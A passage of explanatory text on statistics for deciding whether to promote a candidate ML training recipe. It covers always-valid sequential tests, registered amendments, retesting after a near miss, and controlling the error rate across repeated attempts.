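Always-valid methods let a team check the results after every run without fixing the number of runs in advance. One such method treats each pair of runs, one from the candidate and one from the incumbent, as a bet. The team starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 when the candidate scores higher and by 0.4 when it scores lower. If the two recipes are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. A player who starts a fair game with a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore declare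 the candidate better as soon as the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false positive is at most 5 percent however often it checks.

The stake reaches 20 after seven wins in a row (1.6⁷ = 26.8), or after nine wins and one loss. The method doesn't require estimating a standard deviation or assuming a normal distribution, so it remains exact with only a few runs, but it doesn't use the size of the differences. The team has to fix the multipliers in advance. Multipliers of 1.6 and 0.4 suit a candidate that wins 80 percent of pairs, for which the stake takes about 17 pairs on average to reach 20.

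Always-valid intervals for average scores use the size of the differences, but they are wide. If the team knows the standard deviation and tunes the method for about ten pairs, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many pairs. Estimating the standard deviation from the same few runs widens the interval further. For most promotion decisions, where each run is expensive and the budget is known, two planned looks are a better choice. Always-valid methods suit teams that keep training new runs of the same recipes anyway.

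### Amendments and second attempts

Rules sometimes need changing because of a mistake or a technical problem. A valid amendment is dated, gives its reason, leaves the old text readable and comes before anyone has seen the results it affects. Singh's replacement for the missing baseline meets these conditions. So does Liu and Tan's change to a smaller batch size, which they recorded after their program ran out of memory but before they launched the runs.

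Researchers can sometimes amend the decision rule after seeing some results, if the amendment applies only to new runs. Li and Sreedhar had found that adding examples of the lost grammatical rule to the training data did not bring it back. They then saw that this result was open to objection, because about a third of the examples had arrived after the model lost the grammatical rule. They registered new runs in which all the examples came early, and stated in advance what each possible outcome would mean. None of the three runs recovered the grammatical rule. The original verdict stayed in the record, unchanged, as a failed prediction.

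After a near miss, the team knows exactly which change would have produced a pass, so no amendment to the same comparison is credible. The team needs a new rule and new seeds. Liu and Tan had a near miss before their 18-seed test. They had registered a nine-seed test of an earlier version of their method, which showed an average gain of 1.09 points with a t interval from −0.10 to 2.27. The method failed because the rule required the whole interval to lie above zero.

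After the first test failed, they registered a new one with a changed method and 18 new seeds, rather than adding nine seeds to the original nine. The new registration is dated one day after the first, and the paper reports the earlier failure beside the pass. After the new test, they also trained the earlier version with the same 18 seeds. It gained 1.14 points (0.69 to 1.58), slightly more than the changed version, so the change was probably unnecessary. They label this comparison as unregistered because they planned it after seeing the main result.

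The small number of seeds, to which Liu and Tan attribute the first failure, explains only part of it. The first nine seeds also happened to vary more than the new ones, which is common with so few. Their interval implies a standard deviation of 1.54 points, compared with 0.90 for the same version on the new seeds. With the smaller spread, nine seeds would have been enough to pass.

Retesting a failed candidate raises the chance of promoting it by mistake, even with fresh seeds. If a candidate with no real gain has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each time, two attempts raise the chance to 4.9 percent and ten raise it to 22 percent. A team can limit the number of attempts or halve the allowed error rate each time. With 2.5 percent for the first attempt, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, the total never exceeds 5 percent. Candidates resubmitted with trivial changes must count as further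 attempts, because otherwise a team can rename a failed recipe and start again.

The failed runs can serve as a pilot for the next attempt. The team in the eight-seed example missed its harm limit by 0.06 points. If the candidate's true increase in harmful answers is the 0.5 points the team measured, the team would need about 19 new pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing. If 19 pairs cost more than the candidate is worth, the team should keep the incumbent and work on the next recipe.
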